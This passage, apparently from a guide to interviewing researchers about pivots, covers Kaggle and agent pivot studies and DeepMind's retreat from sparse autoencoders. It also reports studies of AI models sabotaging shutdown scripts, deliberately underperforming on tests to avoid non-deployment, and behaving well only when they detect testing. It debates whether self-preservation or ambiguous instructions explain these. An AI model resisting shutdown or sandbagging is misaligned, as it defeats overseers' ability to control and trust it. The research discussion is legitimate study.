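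Commanders compared options side by side at 38% of functional decision points and 61% of organisational ones, and responded automatically at 49% and 26% respectively. They were equally good at recognising both kinds of situation, and did so without weighing rival explanations 68% of the time for each. But they more often knew what to do about functional problems. When they recognised a problem at once, they responded automatically in 75% of functional cases and 33% of organisational ones.

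A research pivot has elements of both functional and organisational decisions. Suppose a method loses to a simple baseline for the third time. Seeing that it is in trouble is like a functional judgment. Deciding what to do is more organisational, because it involves the colleague whose idea it was, the junior researcher who needs a paper, and the computing time already booked. If the pattern from the fires holds, experienced researchers will recognise a failing direction fairly quickly but take much longer to settle on a response. This prediction rests on only 31 organisational decisions, all from one set of fires. Taynor and colleagues attribute the difference to experience, since the commanders rose through the ranks by fighting fires and had less practice with organisational problems. Many research leaders likewise have more practice with research than with organisational problems. Another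 possible explanation is that organisational problems offer more options and more time to compare them.

Questions about options will probably get fuller answers from researchers than they did from fire commanders. The interviewer should also talk to several members of a team and ask each what they thought the others wanted, because knowledge of other people's aims was a critical element in 85% of the commanders' decisions.

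The wildland study also shows that the moment of action can be the wrong moment to ask about. At 13 decision points, commanders saw that a situation would require action later and waited for it to develop. One recognised that a fire would outgrow the team fighting it, then watched it for a full day before calling in a more qualified team. A research leader who privately gives a method until the end of the month does something similar. The important cues would be those the leader had when setting the deadline, perhaps weeks before telling anyone.

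The biggest difference is that a fire commander usually gets feedback within hours, while a team that drops a research direction may never get any. This affects both the interviewee's expertise and the interviewer's ability to judge the choice. Someone who has fought fires for 24 years has seen how most of them ended, but a researcher with as many years of experience may have seen the outcome of only a few abandoned directions. The researcher's confidence in a cue should therefore count for less.

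### Counting changes of direction without interviews

Interviews are slow, but changes of direction can also be detected from the records people leave as they work. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,465 histories of saved code versions from 134 competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. In seven of the competitions, the study also ran two AI agents, each with a twelve-hour limit. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, improves one solution step by step, while MLEvolve develops several variants in parallel. Both used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026.

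Yan and colleagues trained language models to label each edit. They define a pivot as an edit that changes the backbone (the main model a solution builds on), the data representation, the training objective or the validation scheme (how an entrant estimates a solution's score). Humans pivoted on 25% of edits, Codex on 9% and MLEvolve on 58%. Codex's six longest runs had rates between 1.6% and 4.8%, while four very short ones had 0%, 0%, 57% and 63%. Pooling all its edits gives 2.8%. Codex clearly pivoted less than humans in the long runs, but the 9% figure is unreliable.

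To test whether pivots improved results, the team scored each of the three edits after a pivot as +1 if the result improved and −1 if it got worse. The average was +0.089 for humans and −0.008 for MLEvolve, which changed direction more than twice as often as the humans did but saw no average benefit.

People also went back to approaches they had set aside. Yan and colleagues counted a return when a version resembled a much earlier one more than its immediate predecessor, with something different in between. The better human competitors did this on 9% of eligible versions, and 78% of those returns ended with a higher score than the version they went back to. At the 9% rate, Codex would have returned about 60 times and MLEvolve about 31 times, but Codex returned once and MLEvolve never did. Codex recovered from 89% of its setbacks, compared with 79% for the better humans, but it did so by continuing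 to adjust what it had.

The team then wrote a planning prompt of about a thousand tokens based on the human histories and repeated it to Codex every 30 minutes. Scores improved in five of the seven competitions and changed no more than noise would explain in the other two. Repeating a reminder without the planning advice did not help. Codex adopted several habits, such as making small edits early and adding new models to a combined solution instead of re-weighting the old ones. The prompt also banned testing on a single held-out portion of the data, and Codex stopped doing this entirely, though the better humans still did it about a quarter of the time.

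The prompt also told Codex to rotate between kinds of work, such as validation, features and models. Codex switched its main kind of work on 2.2% of steps, compared with 7.1% before the prompt and 13% to 14% for humans. So it followed rules about what to do much better than it learned when to switch. Heuristics taken from interviews could have the same weakness if the interviewer records the action but not the cue for it.

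The Kaggle histories don't contain the cues either. One top-ranked competitor, in a contest to predict how difficult texts are to read, switched to a larger model and in the same edit fixed an error in how the code loaded saved weights. The error score fell from 0.535 to 0.509. The edit's labels, optimisation and debugging, are reasonable, but they don't show whether the competitor noticed something in the predictions, read a forum post or had already planned the switch. In a hand check of 100 edits, reviewers agreed with the intent labels 81% of the time, but this only measures whether two readers would describe an edit the same way. Yan and colleagues say that the labels do not record what a developer was thinking.

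The dataset also leaves out most people who gave up quickly, because it includes only histories with at least five versions over three days. So it is better for studying how people drop an approach than how they drop a whole competition.

Hill and colleagues studied the "pivot penalty" on a much larger scale in a 2025 *Nature* paper. For each scientific paper, they compared the mix of journals in its reference list with the mix its author had cited over the previous three years, and scored the difference from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% reached the top 5% of citations for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. They found a similar penalty in patents, and it has grown over the past five decades.

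This is strong evidence that research far from an author's earlier work has less impact on average, but much weaker evidence that any particular researcher was wrong to move. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of the study under an earlier title, praises its data and breadth but questions the use of journals in place of fields. The reviewer also thinks the benefits of pivoting need more attention and suggests that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result.

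Readers may also treat newcomers differently. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that people who change discipline already face a penalty when they apply to PhD programmes, before they have much of a reputation to lose. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the penalty, which suggests that part of it comes from how evaluators see an applicant's connections. But prejudice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the students who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

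The journal measure would miss most of the changes of direction that matter in alignment research. A team that gave up sparse autoencoders for linear probes would go on citing the same few conferences and preprints, so it would score close to zero. Hill and colleagues' method can detect a change as large as a biologist moving into computer science, and TraceML's can detect one as small as a new training objective. Most of the decisions an interviewer would want to ask about are somewhere between these in size.

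Meeting notes record the reason for a change at the time of the decision, which is a great advantage over later recollection. Kambhamettu and colleagues read the notes of four finished computer science projects and found 21 pivots that began with something the team had read. In nine, the team moved away from existing work to make its contribution distinct. In the other twelve, it moved closer to existing work, for instance by copying an established evaluation method. The researchers counted a pivot only if the notes named a specific paper or body of literature as the reason for a change, or as something to review in making one. But notes include only the reasons somebody chose to write down, and this counting rule excludes pivots that began with a strange-looking graph or an argument.

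### Choosing the incidents

Asking researchers about their best decisions will produce rules that sound wise but may be useless. A study needs at least four kinds of case: directions the team dropped too early, directions it dropped too late, persistence that paid off and persistence that failed. The invented figures below, for 50 projects in which the team came across an odd result, illustrate why.

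| What the team did | Project went well | Project went badly | Share that went well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped its plan to pursue the odd result | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| Kept to its plan | 4 | 6 | 40% |

An interviewer who spoke only to the 12 successful teams would learn that eight of them had pursued the odd result, and might recommend pursuing odd results. But 32 of the 38 unsuccessful teams had done the same, and teams that kept to their plan succeeded twice as often. Even the full table wouldn't prove that pursuing odd results does harm, because teams whose plans are already failing may be the quickest to abandon those plans.

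Nobody is likely to run 50 of these interviews. Researchers with time for 24 might choose 12 successes and 12 failures. Their success rate would mean nothing because they fixed it themselves, but they could still compare how often a cue or rule appears in each group. With these figures, they would expect to find the rule in about eight successes and ten failures. That gap is too small to show anything, but seeing it would stop them from presenting the rule as the cause of success.

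Directions that a team dropped too early are the hardest to find, because there is usually no evidence that they would have worked. Such evidence can exist if another group continued with the same idea and succeeded, or if the original team came back to it later, as the Kaggle competitors often did. Neither is proof, since better models or tools may have made the idea workable in the meantime. To find cases of persistence that failed, interviewers could use a question from Chappidi and Singh's survey, which asked practitioners about projects that their organisation had continued although the respondent thought it should have stopped. The respondent is blaming somebody else, so the interviewer also needs to hear from whoever wanted to go on. Someone outside the team should judge how each project turned out, and preferably write down the grounds for that judgement before the interviews, because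 knowing an outcome changes what people remember.

The wildland study partly tests the worry that people will pick flattering incidents. The firefighters chose 68 of the decision points and the observers chose 42. Taynor and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sets in how long the decisions took or how often they were automatic. That is mildly reassuring, but they did not compare how well the decisions turned out. An alignment research team could list every project it started in a given year, including those that never produced a paper, and let the interviewer choose from the list. Each researcher could then add one incident of their own, which would show how much the incidents researchers choose differ from those the interviewer chooses.

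## Dropping an interpretability method: sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 the team gave them lower priority and published its experiments and reasons. A commenter on one of its later posts thanked Nanda for writing openly, because "Most people pivot quietly." The case is good for practicing a critical decision interview because so much is on record that an interviewer can see fairly precisely what the published account leaves out.

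### A year of work on one method

In a spring 2024 progress update, the Google DeepMind team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Team members published improved designs in May and July, and in August they released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of trained autoencoders.

They judged these designs mainly by how closely the rewritten activations matched the originals for a given number of active features. A closer match is presumably better, but nobody knew how close it had to be before the features became useful.

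In the same month as Gemma Scope, Lewis Smith, a member of the team, published *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith accepted that models represent some concepts as directions in their activations. The essay disputes the stronger idea that a model's whole computation consists of such directions, each with a meaning a person could name. A chess program, for example, might move its knights legally without storing the rule separately. If the stronger idea is wrong, larger autoencoders might find more features without explaining how the model works. Smith described this as a personal view, not the team's, and did not present it as an attack on sparse autoencoders, writing "indeed I work on this myself in my day job".

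### Testing the method against a simple probe

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so researchers can't check the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried an indirect check in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. They reasoned that if the features were a real advance, people should already be able to use them to do something that is otherwise hard. They wanted an objectively scored task that people outside interpretability cared about and on which SAEs might have an edge.

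The DeepMind team chose the task of detecting whether a user's message has a harmful purpose. The standard tool for this is a dense linear probe, which uses all of the model's activations at one layer. They compared it with a sparse probe, which uses only one or a few of the autoencoder's features. They did not expect the sparse probe to do better on messages like those in the training data, but thought it might on unfamiliar messages, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less able to learn accidental patterns.

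The model was a chat version of Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. The team combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless instructions from another. They disguised some of the harmful requests to get past a model's refusals, and placed some alarming text inside innocent requests. For the unfamiliar set, they used different sources, along with disguises that did not appear in the probes' training data. This gave 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones.

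The score is the probability that a probe rates a random harmful message above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single feature could not fit even the training data. A sparse probe with about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on similar messages, but it did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had predicted it would do better.

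The researchers then wondered whether the autoencoders were at a disadvantage because they had been trained on ordinary text and never on the model's own replies in conversation. They retrained some from scratch on chat data and gave others a short period of extra training on it. Both approaches helped by about the same amount, but the extra training closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Several variations on it, such as resetting some of the features first, made no clear difference.

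Another test suggests that the autoencoders discarded relevant information. The team trained dense probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by less than 0.003 on familiar messages. On unfamiliar ones, it lowered the score by 0.048 with the original autoencoders and by 0.039 after their extra training.

The dense probe scored 0.999, so sparse autoencoders could at best have tied it. The task could therefore provide strong evidence against them but only weak evidence in their favour. While inspecting sparse autoencoder features, the team found that one of the best at separating the two datasets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar differences from the data, which presumably made the dense probe more reliable as well.

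Smith and colleagues do not claim to know why the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoders may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some. By the end, the team was less sure that even a perfect autoencoder should perform best on unfamiliar data.

### What changed the team's mind

Smith and colleagues described their probing results as "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also gave weight to negative results from three other projects, on probing, removing knowledge from models and steering a model's behaviour. The few successes that included a fair comparison were mostly in niche settings. They argued that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them.

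Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran the probing project, reported in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. They then looked for conditions in which a few meaningful features ought to help: very little training data, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

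In their main comparison, a hypothetical practitioner has five standard methods and uses whichever scores best on validation data. The researchers added sparse autoencoder probes to the choices and checked whether the practitioner's score on fresh test data improved. Where validation data would be misleading, as with wrong labels, they compared sparse autoencoder probes directly with standard ones. Sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage under any of the conditions. One feature that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on a French translation, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

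Several of their early results had looked much better. When a sparse probe could use every word of a prompt and not just the last, it won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% after the researchers gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine words too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that promising results repeatedly "tricked" the two lead authors until they tried harder to find a strong competitor, and adds, "we really wanted SAEs to win!" They had also believed that only sparse autoencoders could reveal certain flaws in a dataset. Nanda suggested checking this, and they were surprised to find that a plain probe revealed the flaws as well.

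Nanda was a senior author of that paper and Rajamanoharan was a co-author. Arthur Conmy, also on the Google DeepMind team, co-wrote the paper on removing knowledge. So two of the three outside projects shared people with the team whose opinion they changed. The data and most of the work were separate, and the results are still useful evidence, but they are less independent than results from three unconnected laboratories would be. The overlap also means that Nanda probably saw the results well before they were published in February 2025.

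Nanda gave his own reasons in an exchange on X, which the interpretability researcher Sam Marks copied into the comments under the team's post. He said that several attempts at practical tasks had failed, that sparse autoencoders had many known defects, and that their few successes seemed contrived or were about discovery. The defects included missing features and features that fail to respond to some examples of their concept. Nanda added that the team's experiment was only one factor, though "a more emotionally salient one, obviously". This suggests that the event an interviewee remembers best may not be the one that most influenced the decision.

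Marks thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. Even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar data. He saw the experiment as a test of whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, so he considered a failure stronger evidence about interpretability in general than about one technique. Nanda replied that a method justified by its usefulness should be useful for detecting harmful intent, whatever the reason for the failure.

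Marks is probably right that the experiment is weak evidence of how well autoencoders divide up activations, and Smith and colleagues partly concede this. But the team could decide how to spend its time without settling that question. It deprioritised the method rather than abandoning it. Smith and colleagues say they might return to it if they found an important and tractable direction, or if others made progress on its main problems.

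### Unanswered questions

Public sources do not show when the doubts began. Smith had published a sceptical essay seven months before the post. Conmy said on X that he had mostly moved to other kinds of work since the initial experiments. Nanda places the turning point after the first half of 2024 but does not tie it to a particular event. The post is written in one voice, but the eight people who signed it may well have changed their minds at different times.

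Nanda mentioned disagreement within the team about how much weight the harmful-intent result deserved. Neither he nor the post gives names or explains what the others would have preferred to do.

It is also unclear what result would have kept the work going. Smith and colleagues hoped to beat the dense probe, but say that coming close in a different way would also have been encouraging. Nanda said he would have been happy with "close but worse performance". Nobody published a figure for "close", and the post describes the results in two ways. According to its summary, probes with about 20 features did "distinctly worse" on unfamiliar messages. The detailed section reports that sparse probes with five or more features largely closed the gap, although a small gap generally remained. A colleague with a different threshold for "close" could have used the same plot to argue for another few months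 of work.

The alternatives the team names are comparing versions of a model to see what changed, interpreting model organisms of deception, and interpreting models that reason at length before they answer. The team does not explain why these looked better. It also describes a new design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, as an encouraging sign that one known defect could be reduced, but does not say whether anyone proposed trying it on harmful intent.

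### What happened afterwards

In December 2025 the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which it gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It would instead work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on concrete test tasks. This pivot was broader than the March decision and applied to the whole team. Looking back on 2024, the team thought it had made "significant tactical errors" by improving the match between original and rewritten activations instead of testing what the method was good for. It now aims to find out within two weeks whether a new direction shows promise, and to drop it if not.

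Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk the next day, said that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. The question then changed from whether the team was on the way to fully decomposing a model to what it could do with the technique. Sparse autoencoders turned out to be good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

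The team's new favourite example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared never to misbehave, largely because it could tell that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction. The example supports the decision to deprioritise sparse autoencoders but cannot have influenced it, because the model came out after March 2025.

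Another challenge came in February 2026, when Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues published *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They created artificial data with 3,200 known features and trained four autoencoder designs on it. On the more realistic version of the data, the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

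Korznikov and colleagues then compared normal sparse autoencoders, trained on real language models, with versions in which they had fixed or nearly fixed important parts at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the normal ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making precise changes to a model's answers. However, the closest matches often came from a version whose feature directions could move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points, enough to lean substantially towards a real concept. When the directions could not move at all, scores for changing answers fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal training. The researchers present the work as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

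Peng, Movva and colleagues defend the method in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025). They accept that sparse autoencoders may be worse at acting on concepts people already have in mind, but argue that the negative results all concern such tasks and that the method is powerful for discovering unknown concepts. A health researcher, for instance, might use it to find which properties of a text predict an illness. Nanda draws a similar distinction between the two kinds of task, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how much effort discovery deserves.

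Other researchers continued to work on sparse autoencoders. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, provides a larger and more realistic synthetic dataset for evaluating them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026) still drew on the literature about what sparse autoencoders learn and where they go wrong.

### A plan for the interview

The interviewer would talk to Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and Nanda separately, because each could have faced a different decision. Smith and Rajamanoharan led the write-up, Conmy had moved to other work, and Nanda led the team. Before the interviews, the interviewer would prepare a timeline like this one from the public record.

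| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | The team names scaling and basic science of sparse autoencoders as its two main goals |
| May and July 2024 | Team members publish improved designs |
| August 2024 | The team releases Gemma Scope; Smith publishes the sceptical essay |
| Between mid-2024 and March 2025 | The team tests harmful intent, gets poor results and retrains the autoencoders; exact dates unknown |
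| February 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues publish their negative results |
| March 2025 | The team announces that it is deprioritising the method |

The row without dates covers everything an interviewer most wants to know about. Experiment logs and messages could probably fill it in, if Google DeepMind allowed their use. The published account suggests five decision points.

The earliest is the move from improving sparse autoencoders to testing what they could do. The interviewer could ask:

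- What were you working on in the week before someone proposed the test?
- What did you expect it to show?
- If nobody had proposed it, what would you have done next?

The team then chose harmful intent as the task. A different task, particularly one about discovery, might have led to a different decision.

- Which other tasks did you consider?
- How close to the dense probe would have been close enough, and did anyone write that down?

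Then the first results came in and the team retrained the autoencoders when it could have stopped, or changed the task.

- What was on the screen when you first thought the results were disappointing?
- What made you suspect the training data?
- How many variations did you intend to try?

The interviewer should next ask about the decision to deprioritise sparse autoencoders and establish what each person knew at the time, because a result can circulate among colleagues for months before publication.

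- Which outside results had you seen by then, and in what form?
- What did the people who disagreed want to do?
- Which planned experiment did you cancel?

Last, the team chose what to do instead.

- What had you seen of the new directions that made them look promising?
- Was anyone already working on them?

The table below shows how the interviewer would sort the answers. **Every answer is invented**, and none is based on what team members have said in interviews.

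| Decision point | Cue | Heuristic | Only a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the method | "The score had gone up again, and I couldn't name one thing we could now do." | "If a number keeps improving and I can't say what it buys us, I look for a task." | "That score was never the right target." |
| Choosing the task | "Someone showed us a probe that broke as soon as the prompts changed." | "Test a method where its supporters expect it to win." | "Harmful intent matters for safety." |
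| Retraining | "The best feature was responding to rude messages, not dangerous ones." | "Check what a method was trained on before blaming the method." | "We wanted to be fair to it." |
| Deprioritising | "Every variation landed on the same line of the plot." | "When three changes that ought to matter don't, stop tuning." | "The field had put too much into it." |
| Choosing new work | "Two people had already started comparing model versions in their spare time." | "Notice what people pick up without being asked." | "It was closer to the problems that matter." |

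An answer counts as a cue if it refers to something the person noticed at a particular time, which the interviewer can try to find in a log or a message. A heuristic should apply to other projects too, so the interviewer can ask when the person last followed it and when they ignored it. The rationales may all be true, but a person could give any of them without having been present for the decision, and could have thought of it a year later.

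"We wanted to be fair to it" is the hardest to classify, because Smith and colleagues do give fairness as a reason for the retraining. An interviewer should ask what had looked unfair instead of dismissing it. If the answer is a particular feature or plot, that is the cue.

The interviewer should not mention anything that happened after March 2025 during the first three sweeps. The interviewees already know most of it, but a reminder would make their recall less reliable. If the interviewer mentions the random-baseline tests while building the timeline, a researcher may recall having suspected all along that the scores meant little. If the interviewer mentions Peng and colleagues' paper, the same researcher might recall always having seen the method as a tool for discovery. Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how far one foresaw an outcome, could produce either memory.

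Smith's later comments make it hard to tell how strong these doubts were in August 2024. In a review of the 2024 essay, Smith wrote that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. In another later comment, Smith described the essay as hedging to avoid announcing that sparse autoencoders were doomed. Smith may have already thought so in August 2024 and been polite to colleagues, or may have had milder doubts that looked stronger after the following year. The essay itself shows real scepticism about the theory, but it also says that the method could be useful even if the theory were false.

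The interviewer would hear Smith's whole story before showing any documents. In the second sweep, they would bring out the essay and other material from before the decision to check the order of events. If Smith mentioned something from a later period, the interviewer would note it with its date and, without arguing, return to what Smith knew at the time.

The later evidence belongs in the fourth sweep, among the "what if" questions. The interviewer could ask whether the team would have retrained the autoencoders if it had seen the random-baseline results in January 2025, and whether Nanda would have kept half the team on the method if the team had chosen a discovery task and the method had won. The answers could show a good deal about how these researchers judge a method now, and the interviewer should record them separately from the cues of 2024 and 2025.

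## Reframing a model-organism study and trusting a surprising result

Google DeepMind's team announced that it was deprioritising sparse autoencoders, so an interviewer knows roughly when that pivot happened. A reframing is harder to date because the experiments stay the same and only the account of what they show changes. It is also hard to date a team's decision to believe a surprising result, because the published evidence is what finally convinced the team and may have little to do with what first made someone examine the result more closely.

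Two episodes from 2025 have enough of a public record for an interviewer to prepare. In the first, some AI models appeared to resist being shut down, and other researchers then attributed the behaviour to confusion over instructions. The second is the discovery of emergent misalignment. Only the second involves a model organism in the strict sense, because the shutdown tests used ordinary commercial models in an artificial situation. But the shutdown tests raise a question that researchers have to answer in every model-organism study, which is whether the behaviour reflects a lasting trait of the model or the experimental setup.

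### Models that interfered with a shutdown

In May 2025 the AI safety organisation Palisade Research announced the results of a shutdown test. A model worked through easy maths problems, and after the third it received a warning that the computer would shut down when it asked for the next one. The prompt had told it to allow the shutdown. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), every Claude, Gemini and Grok model complied, but OpenAI's codex-mini failed to in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1.

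Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) published the fuller account in July, in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*. They reported that o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it. They concluded that OpenAI's models sometimes disobeyed explicit instructions and that people could not safely interrupt them. They noted that researchers had predicted for decades that smarter systems would learn to prevent their own shutdown to reach their goals.

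By then the Palisade team had heard a rival explanation from commenters on the May announcement, who said the models had received conflicting instructions, since a model that allows a shutdown can't finish its maths problems. Schlatter and colleagues tested this with four prompts that stated, with increasing emphasis, that shutdown came first. Resistance fell, but Codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests after being told to accept it even with the task unfinished. Moving the instruction to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, made sabotage more frequent, the opposite of what OpenAI's training is meant to achieve.

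Palisade also looked for a survival drive. When the team warned the models that they would never run again after the shutdown, resistance rose substantially in every model tested. The team thought this prompt was unrealistic and found the result hard to interpret. One member later commented on the post that a survival drive was only one hypothesis, and mostly not one the team considered a good explanation. Palisade only weakly held this most alarming interpretation, although some readers evidently thought it was the main claim.

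### The same behaviour read as confusion

Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the test from the transcripts Palisade had released. Their write-up, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reports 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro under each of several conditions.

| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
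| To allow a shutdown if a message announced one | 84% |
| That allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

The way failures were counted probably explains much of why the 7% looks alarming and why the 84% seems to clash with Palisade's finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when told to allow a shutdown. Palisade counted only successful sabotage as a failure, whereas the Google DeepMind team counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem. Many of the failures in the 7% condition were attempts to hand in the answers early or save them. But some runs with the advance warning included attempts to disable the shutdown script.

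The team read the reasoning that Gemini writes out before acting. In every run where the model had been warned and still did not comply, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least keep its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, compared with 33% of the failures without a warning. Another copy of Gemini classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample. A team member compared the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early. Most players would assume that the announcement was part of the puzzle.

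The experiments separate the two readings fairly well for this environment. Threatening the model with deletion did not bring resistance back, as it should have if the model were trying to survive. Resistance also stopped once the task was done or no longer came first, which fits a model trying to finish its task. The team also gave o3 and o4-mini the clarified prompts it had written for Gemini. Neither resisted in 500 runs, so the team had probably not tuned the wording to Gemini's quirks.

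But the decisive prompt changed two things at once. Besides setting the priority, it told the model to keep requesting problems, because the team had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the missing 16% may therefore never have been resistance. The team also tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, where they worked less well than its own prompts, and took this as more evidence that models are sensitive to wording. The result also means that only some clear instructions remove the behaviour, and nobody explained in advance which ones would.

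Independent tests supported the new reading. A commenter under Palisade's post suspected that the models were acting as they do in training, where a program checks their final answers. The commenter rewrote the prompt so that accepting a shutdown counted as success. Evasion fell to 0 in 100 runs for o3 and o4-mini and 1 in 100 for codex-mini. Adding the line about never running again raised it to at most 2 in 100. The o3 result is the most convincing because the commenter had not used that model while adjusting the prompt. A participant in a one-week project later repeated the exercise with o4-mini for BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, and clearer instructions again removed the behaviour.

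Not everyone accepted that the reframing made the result less worrying. One commenter under the Google DeepMind post argued that a model which disables a shutdown to finish its maths has followed exactly the reasoning people fear, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal, and that clear instructions merely outweighed that reasoning this time. Someone defending the post agreed on the numbers but replied that wanting to finish a task is different from a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that the experiment was no longer evidence for that tendency. The defender's point is sound as far as the evidence goes, but the commenter is worried about future models with longer tasks, and 1,000 runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro can't show whether that worry is justified.

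### When the reading changed

Strictly speaking, the reframing happened between two organisations. Palisade Research did not withdraw its result, and its later fundraising post, *Help keep AI under human control*, says that models resisted being turned off more than it had expected. The post attributes this to current training, which it says produces models that "go hard" at tasks. That explanation is closer to Google DeepMind's reading than to a survival drive.

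Neel Nanda is the more useful interview subject because his own view changed. He told 80,000 Hours that he was "kind of concerned" when he first saw the result, and wanted to do the project because he thought it might be real. His manager had always thought it was boring. Nanda says he turned out to be wrong. His colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan began with the simplest available method, reading the model's reasoning, and according to Nanda "this completely worked. So we ended the project there."

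A little later in the same interview, however, Nanda describes the experiments with changed prompts, so the project did not end when Rajamanoharan read the reasoning. Perhaps the reading convinced Nanda, and the experiments were meant to convince everyone else. But someone on the team wrote that they were surprised by how well the new prompts worked, so they were presumably not certain of the explanation before testing it.

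The project's origin is unclear too. The write-up thanks Rohin Shah for suggesting the investigation. Nanda says he wanted to do it, and doesn't name the manager who was unimpressed. Both accounts could be true, since someone who finds a result boring may still suggest a quick study to show why.

The Google DeepMind post appeared after Palisade's post of 5 July 2025 and before late August, when other posts were already linking to it. But BlueDot's replication write-up places Palisade's report in September and Google DeepMind's reply shortly afterwards. An interviewer who relied on that timeline would wrongly treat the reply as a response to the September paper, which came out later.

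The interpretation also became firmer as people retold it. In the summer of 2025, the team wrote that the environment provided little evidence of self-preservation as a motive, but that they had not ruled it out. In March 2026, *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, a post that Rajamanoharan and Nanda advised on, used the episode as a cautionary example and called the behaviour an artefact of unclear instructions, "not self-preservation". The post contains no new shutdown experiments. A researcher interviewed in 2026 might well remember the firmer version and report it as what the team thought in 2025.

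That post also drew a general rule from the episode. If clarifying the task's priorities makes a behaviour vanish, ambiguous instructions probably caused it. The post's two lead authors applied this rule to a test in which a model reads that scoring above 50% in arithmetic will prevent its deployment. DeepSeek's R1 deliberately did badly in about 60% of runs, and its reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score. Two different rewrites of the instructions reduced the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to 0%. The two authors conclude that neither model cared enough about deployment to underperform. However, the rewrites also made the consequences less prominent, for example by moving them to a changelog at the end of the file, so the rates may have fallen because the models paid less attention to the consequences.

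An interviewer would want to talk to Nanda and Rajamanoharan separately. For Nanda, the questions concern his first reaction:

- When you first saw Palisade's numbers, what did you think was going on, and whom did you tell?
- What exactly did your manager find boring about the result?
- When did you stop thinking that it might be real? What had you read or seen that day?

Rajamanoharan did the reading and the experiments:

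- What did you expect to find in the model's reasoning before you opened it?
- Which run first looked like confusion? Did any run look like something else?
- How many versions of the clarified prompt did you try, and what happened with the first?
- If the model had still resisted in 5% of runs, what would you have done next?

The question about 5% matters most because the 100% result made the decision easy. If a few cases had been left over, the team would have had to decide whether they were noise, bad wording or a sign of what it was looking for. Palisade faced a similar choice because some resistance remained with its clarified prompts. The interviewer could ask Schlatter and colleagues which comment led them to write those four prompts, and how low resistance would have had to fall before they described the result differently.

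### From a low self-rating to a paper

Jan Betley and colleagues had a different problem with emergent misalignment. They had one strange number from a side experiment, and nobody had offered a worrying interpretation that needed checking. They had to decide how much time to spend on it.

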